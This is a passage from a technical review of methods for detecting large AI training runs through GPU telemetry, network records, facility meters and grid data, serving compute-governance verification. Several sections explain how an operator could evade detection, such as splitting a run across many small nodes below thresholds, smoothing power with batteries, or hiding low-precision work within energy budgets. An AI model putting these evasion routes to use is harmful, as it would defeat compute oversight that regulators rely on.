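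Go and colleagues also ran inference on their H200 cluster. It drew less power than training on average, but its peaks remained high. They did not try to classify workloads as training or inference. A measure from Wang and colleagues might help. It compares the rise or fall in total power with the sum of the rises or falls on individual GPUs, and a high value means that the GPUs' power draw rises and falls together. Wang and colleagues calculated it only within single nodes, so how well it would distinguish training from inference across a cluster is unknown.

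### Slow machines, breakdowns and restarts

A cluster of this size rarely runs without disruption. Kimpson and colleagues note that one slow component can delay the whole job and change its cadence. In one of Go and colleagues' runs, a power fault in a single node made its GPUs more than four times slower and disrupted the entire pipeline.

Studies differ on the usual cause of slowdowns. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examined jobs at ByteDance and found that the main causes were uneven pipeline stages, texts of uneven length and pauses while the software clears unused memory. Machine faults were a rare but severe cause. Jiang and colleagues, who work on a Huawei platform, cite research that attributes more than 81% of slowdowns in large jobs to network congestion. The findings may differ because the clusters do, which is a reason to test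 a detector on more than one cluster. Uneven texts can make step times vary from one step to the next, whereas congestion may lengthen many steps in a row.

Breakdowns also become more frequent as clusters grow. CoreWeave's *Why Distributed Training Fails at Scale* cites research at Meta that puts the average time to a failure at 7.9 hours for 1,024 GPUs and 1.8 hours for 16,384. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 GPUs stopped 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, but Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. *Minder*, by Deng, Shi and colleagues, reports that a large training job at ByteDance has two faults a day on average, and that these can halt it for hours.

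A stopped job can take a while to restart. PyTorch, a widely used software library, waits about ten minutes by default before it reports that a machine has stopped responding. ByteDance's checks shortened this to between 2 and 60 seconds for the faults in its study. On the 1,024-GPU cluster, a ten-minute wait every 7.9 hours would take up about 2% of the cluster's time. During the wait, NVML could report a GPU as fully utilised because a communication program is still running, even though the GPU draws little power and does no training.

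Losing 2% of the windows matters little for a classifier monitoring a run that lasts weeks. Breakdowns are a bigger problem for a signature check on permitted inference. If inference broke down as often as training, a 90-minute reference recording would have about an 83% chance of containing no breakdowns, so the first one afterwards would probably raise an alarm.

Planned interruptions, such as checkpoints, add to the variation. Operators may also move jobs between machines. Zabreyko and colleagues propose this to relieve congestion, and measured about nine seconds of system overhead for a move on a five-node test cluster. In their simulation of 1,024 GPUs, the system looked for better placements every 102 minutes on average. A verifier monitoring one GPU could then record one job ending and another starting when neither had finished, so it would need to know where each job had moved.

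### Reconstructing jobs from network traffic

Network records can link the GPUs that belong to one job, which readings from individual chips cannot do directly. Jiang and colleagues' tool, LLMPrism, uses copies of packet information that the switches send to a separate server. It needs no change to the tenants' software and no knowledge of their settings. It works as follows:

1. Each GPU starts as a group of its own. Whenever a record shows data passing between two GPUs, the tool merges their groups.
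2. It joins groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers.
3. For each pair of communicating GPUs, it looks for sudden changes in the gaps between transfers. Gaps within a training step are much shorter than gaps between steps, so these changes mark where one step ends and the next begins.
4. It counts the different transfer sizes in each step. If there is usually only one size, it labels the pair as pipeline-parallel, and otherwise as data-parallel.
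5. It corrects inconsistent labels. If GPUs A and B share gradients, and so do B and C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group.
6. It takes the end of each burst of data-parallel traffic as the end of a step and builds a timeline for every GPU.

The second stage compensates for the traffic that stays inside servers. In the 1,024-GPU layout, traffic through the switches would show eight separate groups of 128 GPUs, each with one GPU from every server. All eight groups occupy the same 128 servers, so the tool would correctly join them into one job. The same rule would wrongly join two unrelated jobs that each used four GPUs in the same servers.

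Jiang and colleagues have run the tool since October 2024 on a platform that serves hundreds of internal users and partner organisations. In a test on 2,880 GPUs, it found 19 jobs from one minute of records, and the tenants confirmed the result. The team then checked the pipeline and data-parallel labels on five 1,024-GPU jobs. With one minute of data, 96% of the labels were correct before the fifth stage and 100% after it. On another 1,024-GPU job, the reconstructed timeline differed from the software's records by no more than 0.3%.

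LLMPrism labels any group of communicating GPUs as a training job, and Jiang and colleagues did not test it on inference. A presentation by the company Clockwork (2025) shows the same back-end network cards carrying both training and inference, while a separate network handles training data, logs and checkpoints. If a cluster also served large models across several nodes, LLMPrism would presumably label those services as training too.

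The records might still contain enough information to distinguish training from serving. When a company serves 16 copies of a model, the copies can answer different requests without exchanging data, so the switches would record 16 separate groups of eight nodes, whereas training would connect all 128. The direction of traffic could also help, because a training pipeline sends intermediate results forwards and gradients of similar size backwards, while a serving pipeline sends results forwards and returns little more than the chosen token.

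Neither clue would be perfect, because some services spread experts over many nodes or send intermediate results from machines that handle prefill to machines that handle decode. A fair test would run these services and training on the same cluster and compare the records. There is good evidence that training has the regularity this test would rely on. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also used the traffic pattern of large-model training to find faulty network components, and located failures with 95.7% accuracy.

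### Training across distant sites

Some large training runs already extend beyond one data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. The paper distinguishes "distributed" training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from "decentralised" training, in which volunteers or other independent parties contribute computers without a central coordinator.

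Newer methods reduce traffic between sites by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Kryś and colleagues report that this often reduces communication by a factor of up to 500. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised once every 38 minutes. Such projects have trained models with up to about 10 billion weights, and as of 2025 these models performed worse than others of similar size.

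These methods remove only some of the signals described above. Suppose the 16 copies in the example each ran on 64 GPUs at a different site, and the sites exchanged updates every 500 steps. At 4.3 seconds a step, that would be once every 36 minutes. A minute of network records would usually show only pipeline traffic, so LLMPrism would lack the bursts it uses to mark the end of a step. The GPUs would still run forward passes, backward passes and optimizer updates, and power would still dip in every step while the pipeline emptied and refilled.

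If each site were a single server, its GPUs would run under conditions close to those in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. Reducing communication between sites may therefore weaken detection by chip telemetry less than detection by network monitoring.

Ansari cites research suggesting that large-scale training can now use a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between machines, and warns that frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. This warning seems right for methods that look for one huge, tightly connected facility. It is less convincing for monitors on each chip, but those would have to be installed wherever training might take place. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes dividing training into parts that run on consumer hardware, which chip monitoring confined to data centres would not cover.

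### Runs split between providers

A developer can also divide a run to stay below a legal threshold, a tactic called compute structuring. The parts may run one after another or at the same time, on different accounts or with different cloud providers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that providers could recognise the parts and add them up. The paper contains no experiment. Its argument depends on there being fewer than ten capable providers, and on those providers identifying their customers, recording basic measurements of each workload and sharing information about large ones.

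The argument also requires each provider to classify its own workloads. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the defence collapses if a customer can disguise training as something else. Seferis and Fist propose a deliberately crude classification based on three quantities:

- *C*, the total number of operations the hardware could have performed
- *R*, the number of operations per second
- *B*, the bandwidth between nodes.

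A workload that reaches all three thresholds counts as "training", and one that reaches any of them counts as "potentially training". A second procedure then adds up each customer's flagged workloads if they run one after another, or if they run in parallel and exchange enough data.

The first procedure doesn't separate training from inference. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting *C* at 10²⁴. An H200 can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so any customer who rented 1,024 of them would reach *C* in less than two weeks, whatever they ran. A large inference service spread over many nodes could reach all three thresholds and count as training outright. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because so few companies can afford frontier training. But those companies also run some of the largest inference services, so inspectors would keep investigating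 them unless a better classifier could rule those services out.

A training run split into small parts could escape detection, because the second procedure considers only workloads that the first has flagged. If *C* were set at a hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, it would be 10²³, and one node of eight H200s could run for about 145 days before reaching it. The node would also stay well below *R*, which Seferis and Fist would set so low that training a frontier model at that rate would take at least three years, and it would have no traffic between nodes to count towards *B*. At 400 trillion operations per second on each GPU, about 250 such nodes could together perform 10²⁵ operations in those 145 days. The first procedure would flag none of the 250 jobs, so the second would never add them up.

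This plan has serious drawbacks for the developer. Each node would need to hold a full copy of the model. If each weight takes 16 bytes, including its gradient and the optimizer's two averages, eight H200s can hold at most 70 billion weights, and fewer once anything else is in memory. Combining 250 copies only occasionally might also make the model learn much less from the same computation. Seferis and Fist note that the experiments they cite used four servers, far fewer than frontier training would need.

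Their argument is stronger for larger parts that must exchange updates. They expect regular data transfers to reveal a split run even if communication falls a thousandfold, because a training job normally has little reason to send data outside. In the 16-site example, one full set of updates at two bytes per weight is 140 gigabytes. Each site would send this every 36 minutes, or about 5.6 terabytes a day. That would stand out for a job that supposedly served text, but less so for one that served video. Kryś and colleagues add that a developer could spread each exchange over several training steps to hide the pattern, and that linking the parts of a run would be hard unless providers shared information.

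Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if the parts need almost no communication, for example if a developer trains a model's experts separately and combines them at the end. A classifier that recognised training on a single server, however small the job, would help with both this case and the 250 nodes. The evidence for existing detectors is strongest for single servers. The provider would still have to work out which of its many customers' small training jobs belonged together, and a developer using several false identities could make that very difficult.

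## Can training be seen from a rack, facility or grid meter?

A meter on a rack, facility or grid connection measures only the combined power of many GPUs. This can make training easier to detect, because synchronised changes in the GPUs' power draw add up, while independent changes partly cancel out.

### Why more GPUs can make training easier to see

Suppose that *N* GPUs work on one training run and that the power of each falls by *s* watts during every gradient exchange. They all fall at once, so the total falls by *N* × *s*. Suppose that each GPU's power also fluctuates at random, with a standard deviation of *σ* watts. If these fluctuations are independent, their variances add, so the total has a variance of *Nσ*² and a standard deviation of

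*σ*√*N*

If 10,000 GPUs each drop by 210 watts at the same time, their total power falls by 2.1 megawatts. Independent fluctuations of 10 watts per GPU partly cancel, so they add up to only 10 × √10,000 watts, or 1 kilowatt. The drop is therefore 2,100 times as large as the fluctuations across 10,000 GPUs, compared with 21 times on a single GPU.

The 210 watts in this example is 30% of an H100's rated 700 watts. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses 30% as the average drop during gradient exchange, based on published reports. Other sources give much larger drops. According to *EasyRider*, the power drawn by a job on 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 megawatts to 7, a drop of 560 watts per GPU.

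Measurements on small clusters fit the argument. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded two training jobs on up to 16 nodes, each with four H100s, reading power from the chips ten times a second. The standard deviation of total power rose in proportion to the number of nodes, as expected if their power rises and falls together. But this figure covers the whole of each job, including regular pauses to evaluate the model and, in one job, a start-up of about three minutes. In the image-generator job on 16 nodes, total power ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts, largely because of those evaluations. The result therefore shows that the nodes change power together, but not how much of the change comes from individual training steps.

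### A detector that follows a drifting cadence

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues proposed a detector for facility power meters. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they tested detection only on power traces they generated from a model.

For training, they used Ko and Zhu's model, in which power alternates between a high level and one about 30% lower during the gradient exchange. The high phase takes up 55–80% of each step, and both levels vary slightly at random. Steps repeat 0.5 to 1.5 times a second.

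To represent the slowdowns that affect real clusters, Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in the cadence. In their model, step *i* lasts

*Tᵢ* = 1 ÷ [*f₀* × *gᵢ* × (1 + *ξᵢ*)]

Here *f₀* is the run's usual cadence, and *ξᵢ* is a random variation of about 10% that affects only one step. The drift *gᵢ* fluctuates around 1 and stays correlated over about 50 steps.

A test that looks for one fixed frequency loses such a run, because the drift spreads its signal over many frequencies. The new detector follows the signal as it moves. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In each frame, it measures how strongly power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The contrast *L* of a frequency is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame. The detector then searches for the path through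 the frames with the highest score:

*V* = (1/*n*) × max [ Σ *L*(*kⱼ*, *j*) − Σ |*kⱼ* − *kⱼ₋₁*| ]

In this formula, *n* is the number of frames and *kⱼ* is the position of the path in frame *j*, counted in frequency steps of 0.0625 cycles per second. The first sum is higher when the path stays on strong frequencies. The second subtracts one point for every frequency step the path moves. A path that follows a slowly drifting cadence can therefore collect a high contrast while losing few points. Noise also produces strong frequencies, but they are scattered, so a path through many of them has to jump between them and loses points. Engineers developed this kind of tracking for sonar, and astronomers use it to search for gravitational waves.

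The simulated facility devoted 90% of its peak power to one large training run. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. In the comparison facility, inference replaced the large run and the small jobs stayed. The detector flagged a trace as training if *V* exceeded about 0.91, a threshold that gave a false-alarm rate of 1%.

When the operator did not try to hide, the detector caught every run if the standard deviation of the drift was 0.4 cycles per second or less. Detection fell to 99% at 0.8 and 96% at 1.5, which is extreme drift for a cadence of about one step per second. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% at 0.4.

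The 1% rate is approximate because Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that two of their 200 inference traces exceeded it, then measured the rate on the same traces. With so few traces, the true rate could be between about 0.3% and 3.6%, even if real inference behaved exactly like the model.

### How realistic is the simulation?

Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not compared it with measured traces. It combines a constant load with random fluctuations from decode, bursts of prefill at random times and a slow variation in how strongly decode fluctuates. The result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing in inference repeats at a steady rate, because the detector looks for such repetition. The tests show that the tracker can find a drifting rhythm in noise, not that real inference lacks one.

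The model is probably too pessimistic in another respect. Its decode fluctuations are as large as 40% of peak power, as if the whole facility were a single serving system. A large service usually runs many copies of an AI model, and the fluctuations of independent copies would partly cancel.

The training model has better support because Ko and Zhu took its settings from published measurements, but they had no facility recordings to test it against. Kimpson and colleagues recorded training on one A100, and its power rose and fell with each step by only about 0.4%, or a few watts out of 370. A single GPU has no gradients to exchange, so this is not a fair test of a cluster. The result still shows that the method depends almost entirely on the pause while GPUs exchange gradients, which varies widely in length.

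In the simulation, the exchange takes up 20–45% of each step. In the earlier example of a 1,024-GPU run, it took 38% on a slow network but only 2% on a fast one. A formula in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* shows how much this matters. If power is high for a fraction *d* of each step and then drops by *ΔP*, the rhythm at the step frequency has an amplitude of

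(2*ΔP*/*π*) × sin(*πd*)

A 210-watt drop lasting a third of the step gives an amplitude of about 116 watts per GPU, while a 600-watt drop lasting 2% of the step gives only 24 watts. Waits between pipeline stages could increase the amplitude, but overlapping the exchange with computation would reduce it further. Kimpson and colleagues did not test pauses this short.

Some real runs also have steps too long for the detector, which only searches for patterns that repeat at least 0.3 times a second, or about once every 3.3 seconds. The 1,024-GPU example takes 4.3 seconds a step, so it falls outside that range. *EasyRider* reproduces a commercial rack's power trace, in which the largest dips came about every 22 seconds.

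The tracker might still find such runs, because an abrupt drop in power also produces fluctuations at multiples of the step frequency. When the high-power phase lasts 80% of the step, the fluctuation at twice the step frequency is 81% as large as the one at the step frequency itself. For the 1,024-GPU run, this faster fluctuation would occur at about 0.47 cycles per second, which is inside the search range. The verifier could also extend the range downwards and use longer frames. There are no published test results for either approach.

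### What the meter needs

Kimpson and colleagues repeated their simulation with different meters, with these results at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Readings per second | Each reading averages over | Runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | No averaging | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | No averaging | 33% |
| 0.5 | No averaging | No better than chance |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

To detect one-second training steps, the meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A one-second average removes the power variation within each step, however often the meter reports.

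The minimum of two readings a second holds only if the meter does not filter out fast changes before sampling. A meter can accurately record only rhythms up to half its sampling rate, so at two readings a second, any cadence above one step per second appears as a false, slower one. The tracker can still detect the run because the false rhythm falls within its search range. Many meters filter out fast changes to prevent this effect, known as aliasing, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

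The equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the signal. Detection fell to 45–63% if the equipment removed at least 90% of the signal at around 1.0–1.2 cycles per second, but barely changed if it removed half.

Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry detector, by contrast, works well with one reading a second. Its nine measurements from each GPU, and the relationships between them, differ between training and inference even when the detector cannot see individual steps. A facility meter gives one number for everything behind it, and the level of that number mostly reflects how busy the site is. A detector using the meter therefore has to rely on the rhythm of training steps and needs readings frequent enough to show it. At one reading a second, a cadence of 0.9 steps per second would look like 0.1 cycles per second, which is outside the tracker's range.

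Much faster sampling would probably add little at this distance. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), a review of evidence on how data centres behave on the grid, reports that server power supplies spread any change in a facility's power over roughly 50 milliseconds. An optimizer update shared among many GPUs can take less than 10 milliseconds, so the fine detail that a current probe picks up beside one GPU would largely disappear before it reached a facility meter.

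### What grid records show

The clearest grid measurement comes from Dominion, a utility in Virginia. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe about a year of its data from synchrophasors, which are grid sensors with precisely synchronised clocks. The data contained power swings at about 0.40 cycles per second, or one every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first thought they were a stability problem, but longer analysis traced them to a data centre's workload. The frequency is typical of large training runs and lies within the tracker's search range. Synchrophasors usually report 30 or 60 times a second, far more often than the tracker requires.

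This is evidence that a computing workload can produce a steady rhythm visible from the grid. It is weaker evidence about training, because the review does not report that anyone confirmed what the data centre was running, and repetitive batch inference might look similar. The production data from Choukse and colleagues are still the best evidence that known training is visible at large scale, but they include no inference for comparison.

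Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose using readings that grid operators already collect about once a second. Their method looks for data centres in different places whose power rises and falls together, as might happen if they shared one training run. It calculates how the readings from *N* substations vary together over 30 seconds, then finds the share of the variation that a single common pattern can explain. If every pair of substations has the same correlation *ρ*, this share is

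[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] ÷ *N*

For three substations, the share is 0.33 if they vary independently and 1 if they move exactly together. An alarm sounds when the share stays high for long enough.

The test simulated data-centre loads on a standard model of a power grid. The method flagged 52% of the windows in which the loads moved together and 21% of the others, and caught 5 of 13 episodes. A simulated cooling cycle that affected all three sites raised the usual share to 0.52, which left less room between normal operation and an alarm.

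These results provide little evidence about whether training can be detected, because all three sites ran a training-like load throughout, with no inference to compare it with. Chaudhary and colleagues also labelled a window as an episode when the correlation between any two sites exceeded 0.6. They took those correlations from the same calculation that the detector uses, so the test largely compares one measure of correlation with another.

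There are few public measurements of whole facilities. Vercellino and colleagues estimated power profiles for an entire data centre by feeding their recordings of individual jobs into a model of how a site schedules work. None of these studies compares known training with known inference at a facility meter.

Papers also disagree about whether power rises or falls during gradient exchange. Chaudhary and colleagues' paper on grid telemetry describes a brief, large spike, but *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion*, by the same five researchers, describes a drop almost to idle. Ko and Zhu, *EasyRider*, and Choukse and colleagues, who had production data, also describe a drop. A drop is therefore much better supported, at least for large runs that wait for the exchange to finish.

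Whether power regularly spikes or dips makes no difference to Kimpson and colleagues' tracker, because either produces a rhythm at the step frequency. The direction would matter for a detector that looked for the shape of a step. The size of the change matters for both, and published figures range from 30% to more than 80%.

### Batteries and power smoothing

Grid operators want these swings removed because repeated changes of many megawatts can disturb or damage generators. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, a US utility, limits a facility's power fluctuations at its grid connection to 10 megawatts in each narrow frequency band between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second.

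The 2.1-megawatt swing in the 10,000-GPU example would meet this limit without any smoothing, but a run on 100,000 H100s that dropped nearly to idle would exceed it. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* puts that run's total swing at 66.7 megawatts and its main rhythm at 24.9 megawatts. If the limit applies to the amplitude of the main rhythm, the operator would have to reduce that amplitude by about 60%. The tracker worked well when equipment removed half the signal and poorly when it removed 90% or more, so smoothing just enough to meet the limit might leave the run detectable.

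Some equipment smooths far more than that. *EasyRider* is a design for a battery and filter in each rack, which its developers tested on a 10-kilowatt prototype. When the rack's power drops, the battery charges, and when it rises, the battery supplies the difference. The control rule makes the draw from the grid, *G*, follow the rack's draw, *R*, gradually:

rate of change of *G* = *β* × (*R* − *G*)

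The constant *β* is the largest change that the grid operator allows per second, as a share of the rack's maximum power. The share of a swing at frequency *f* that reaches the grid is then

1 ÷ √[1 + (2*πf*/*β*)²]

A limit of 10% per second would let through only 1.6% of a power swing that repeats every second. The 2.1-megawatt swing would shrink to about 33 kilowatts, or 0.5% of the 7 megawatts that 10,000 GPUs draw at full power. That is about the level of meter noise in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation.

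This kind of smoothing also shrinks random fluctuations at neighbouring frequencies by nearly the same factor. The tracker compares each frequency with others in its range, so it might still detect the rhythm with a very accurate meter. But the battery's electronics would add their own noise, and Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load.

They suggest moving the meter between the battery and the chips. The verifier could also meter the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge at the training cadence to hide it. The meter could still be well away from the chips if the battery serves the whole site, but if the batteries are inside the racks, the verifier would need access to every rack and would lose much of the convenience of a facility meter.

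Other forms of smoothing are less of a problem for the tracker. NVIDIA's GB300 systems include capacitors, but these smooth only changes lasting about 60 milliseconds or less, much shorter than a training step. The operator can also run extra calculations during the exchange to keep power up. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the tracker detected every run at every level of extra calculation they tried, but this result may be optimistic because they did not test it on a real cluster.

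### Several runs behind one meter

A site that divides its GPUs among many training runs produces a weaker signal than one that uses them all for a single run. If 10,000 GPUs work on 100 separate runs, the power draw of each run swings by 21 kilowatts. Because the runs are not synchronised, the total fluctuation is about ten times that, or 210 kilowatts, compared with 2.1 megawatts for a single run on all 10,000 GPUs.

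Separate training jobs may affect each other's timing if they share a limit on total power (Le Roux Tardif, 2026, *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*). When their combined draw reaches the limit, the power controls slow down whichever GPUs are computing at that moment. In the paper's theory and simulations, controls that react quickly push the jobs' cycles apart, while controls that react more than half a step late can pull them together. Many nearly identical jobs can also fall into a pattern that repeats at a multiple of their step frequency.

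If jobs did synchronise, their power swings would add in proportion to the number of jobs, and a group of small runs could look like one large run. A verifier enforcing a limit on run size might then accuse an operator that had complied. Le Roux Tardif had no data from a real facility and proposes testing the idea with two jobs under one power limit.

Kimpson and colleagues tested how well the tracker finds a run that makes up only part of the load. It detected every trace, even when the main run's share of peak power fell to 20%. However, they gave the freed power to the other training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own rhythms, so the tracker may have detected one of those instead. In a separate simulation, a classifier that combined the tracker's score with other features detected every run that took up half the load, with unrelated work making up the rest.

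An agreement might allow fine-tuning, or training below a certain size. The tracker would also pick up the power rhythms of these permitted jobs, and the strength of a rhythm does not indicate the run's size. A large run with short pauses could produce the same swing in power draw as a small run with long ones.

### Other causes of a steady rhythm

Electrical equipment can oscillate without any training. On the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the card's power management produced fluctuations at 0.31–0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied. Dominion's 0.40 cycles per second falls within this range, so frequency alone could not distinguish training from power management. But controllers on separate cards should drift independently, so their combined fluctuation should grow only with the square root of the number of cards. They are therefore an unlikely cause of swings large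 enough to see from the grid.

A different oscillation did reach Dominion's grid, at 14.7–14.8 cycles per second for about two hours. The data centre's owner confirmed that it came from the uninterruptible power supplies, which keep the servers running during a power cut. The frequency is far above the tracker's range, but a meter that took two readings a second without averaging or filtering would record it as a false rhythm of 0.7–0.8 cycles per second, in the middle of that range. Averaging each reading over half a second would remove about 96% of the false rhythm. A verifier would be safer with a faster meter that filters its readings than with one that only just meets the minimum rate.

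Some ordinary computing also repeats regularly. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only do prefill under steady demand, and large inference batches such as bulk model evaluations. To see whether more information would help, they calculated eight features of each power trace, including the tracker's score, and tried three classifiers on them. The table shows the share of simulated traces that these classifiers labelled as training.

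| Simulated load | Trains a model? | Labelled as training |
|---|---|---|
| Full training steps that discard each update | No | 100% |
| Gradient calculations with no update | No | 97–100% |
| Repeating non-AI program | No | 100% |
| Oscillating power controller | No | 100% |
| Inference with demand rising and falling regularly | No | 100% |
| Training mixed with an equal load of other work | Yes | 100% |
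| Training with irregular, drifting steps | Yes | 47–100% |

The classifiers had perfectly separated ordinary training from the inference model, but they labelled nearly every periodic load as training. This is partly by design, because Kimpson and colleagues made several of the loads by slightly changing their training model. The table shows that such mistakes can happen, but not how often they would happen in real data centres. Improving the classifier could not correct the error in the first row, because a step that discards its update draws the same power as one that keeps it.

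Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could keep a list of each facility's known rhythms and ignore them, as gravitational-wave astronomers do with interference from their instruments. Making the list would require access to the site's hardware. An operator who knew the list could also adjust a training run to match a listed frequency.

Real training can be irregular enough to weaken the rhythm that a meter would detect, for example when texts of different lengths change the amount of work in each step. In the simulations, moderate variation of this kind hid at most 5% of five-minute windows from detection, while the most extreme setting hid 55%. In a small training experiment, training with that extreme setting took about 267% more computation to reach the same result, so a developer would have little reason to use it except to avoid detection. A test that accumulates evidence over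 a day catches most such runs.

### How much computation does a power trace allow?

Even a perfect meter gives only a loose limit on how much computation a site has done, because the energy used per operation can vary greatly. This makes it hard for a verifier to check the work an operator declares against the site's total energy use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on NVIDIA's A100 and found that it was about 25 times higher in the highest case than in the lowest. Most of this difference came from the number format, because arithmetic on 8-bit numbers uses much less energy than arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. The values of the numbers also mattered, and multiplying zeros used the least energy.

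The meter records only the sum of three unknown parts:

total energy = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead

Suppose the operator declares 16-bit work and the verifier confirms the format. On the A100, this work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. An honest operator might need the higher amount, so the verifier has to allow it. A dishonest operator could do the declared work using 1.10 picojoules per operation and use the remaining 1.09 for hidden 8-bit operations, which need as little as 0.51 each. That is enough for about two hidden operations for every declared one. Reducing overhead, such as idle power, would free up energy for more.

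The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Given both limits, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that an operator might hide up to 1.16 times the number of operations that the GPU could perform at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This worst case assumes that the operator gets every advantage at once. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that matches the energy of honest work and could hide at least 0.41 times the same full-speed number of operations.

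If the verifier can make additional checks, including repeating the declared work under the same operating conditions, the range narrows considerably and the worst case falls to 0.059. These figures come only from A100s, and newer chips with even smaller number formats could give different ones. Even if 0.059 applied across a site with 100,000 GPUs, the operator could still hide as much computation as about 5,900 of them running at full speed.

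## Can training be told apart in shared, busy serving?

A commercial language-model service handles requests from many customers at once, and its load changes from second to second. The researchers who built training detectors mostly recorded the simpler case of one program doing a fixed job on its own GPU. Even Rahman and Tajdari, who have the largest collection of recordings, did not record a model serving many users at once.

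### How a service fills its GPUs

A serving program runs many requests through the model together. With continuous batching, a new request joins as soon as another finishes, so the batch can change with every token. Many programs also use chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into pieces and processes each piece alongside other customers' decode. Wang and colleagues left this option on in their standard setup. Chunked prefill combines both phases of inference in a single pass, which blurs the contrast between high-power prefill and lower-power decode. This makes features that depend on distinct phases, such as autocorrelation, less informative.

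No counter can divide such a pass among the customers, because one calculation serves them all. This matters little for detecting training, because customers who only send prompts can't change the model's weights. The company running the service can, so a verifier checking that company only needs to classify the GPU as a whole.

Some services run prefill and decode on separate pools of GPUs. A GPU in the prefill pool runs one forward pass after another with no decode in between, which makes it the hardest kind of serving to distinguish from training. One of the published classifiers that Kimpson rebuilt flagged all prefill as training. A decode GPU should be easier to distinguish, because it does little arithmetic relative to the data it moves. Power in both pools depends on the load, according to *Analytical Power-Aware Provisioning for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated AI Inference* (2026).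 A signature check would therefore need separate reference recordings for each pool, at several levels of load.

Separate pools also create traffic, because the prefill GPU must send the decode GPU its intermediate results for the whole prompt, known as the KV cache. For the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 megabytes per token, so a 4,000-token prompt produces about 0.5 gigabytes. If the data cross PCIe on the way to another machine, the PCIe readings will show repeated bursts, as they do when GPUs exchange gradients between nodes. However, the cache travels in one direction, while GPUs exchanging gradients both send and receive.

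Operators can also put several models on one machine. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) studied every text request to a commercial platform over a year, 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models. Many models received only occasional traffic, and they suggest letting such models share GPUs. The platform used 875,921 serving instances that year, or about 2,400 new ones a day if each ran only once. When an instance starts, memory use jumps and a lot of data moves in over PCIe, much as at the start of a training job. A detector that relies on memory growth could confuse the two. A service that has been running for days shows no such growth, but Rahman and Tajdari's runs lasted under three minutes on average, so many of their windows must include a start-up.

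### When tenants share one GPU

Attribution becomes a problem when customers rent part of a GPU and run their own programs on it. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (Vamja, Ray and colleagues, 2025) describes the three ways NVIDIA's chips allow this. The table shows which readings a provider could assign to one customer.

| Way of sharing | How the tenants' programs run | Readings for one tenant | Readings for the whole GPU only |
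|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | They take turns on the whole chip | Memory in use | Power, temperature, clock speeds, standard utilisation |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | They run at the same time and share memory and cache | Memory in use | Power, temperature, clock speeds, standard utilisation |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Each has its own partition of cores, cache and memory, with up to seven per GPU | Memory in use, and activity of cores and memory | Power, temperature, clock speeds |

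Even when a GPU is partitioned, the provider may need a different tool to measure each partition's activity. NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide* says that NVML cannot attribute utilisation to individual partitions on the A100 and A30, and recommends DCGM instead. NVIDIA's *Profiling* page says that DCGM reports each partition's activity as averages over intervals of at least a tenth of a second. DCGM requires administrator access, which a cloud provider has but a tenant usually doesn't.

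Rahman and Tajdari's detector would lose at least a third of its input when tenants share a GPU, because four of its nine readings (power, temperature and two clock speeds) cover the whole GPU. Each of the four yields 13 statistics, and power adds five autocorrelations, so at least 57 of the 166 features would combine the activity of all the tenants.

A provider can't isolate one tenant's power use by subtracting the other tenants' use from the total. Vamja and colleagues ran a 32-bit and a 64-bit calculation on one GPU, first separately and then together. The combined power was well below what they expected from the separate measurements. They then tried to estimate each partition's power from its activity counters, but no single model worked across different kinds of workload. Models fitted to particular workloads did better, but a provider can't choose the right one without already knowing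 what the tenant is running.

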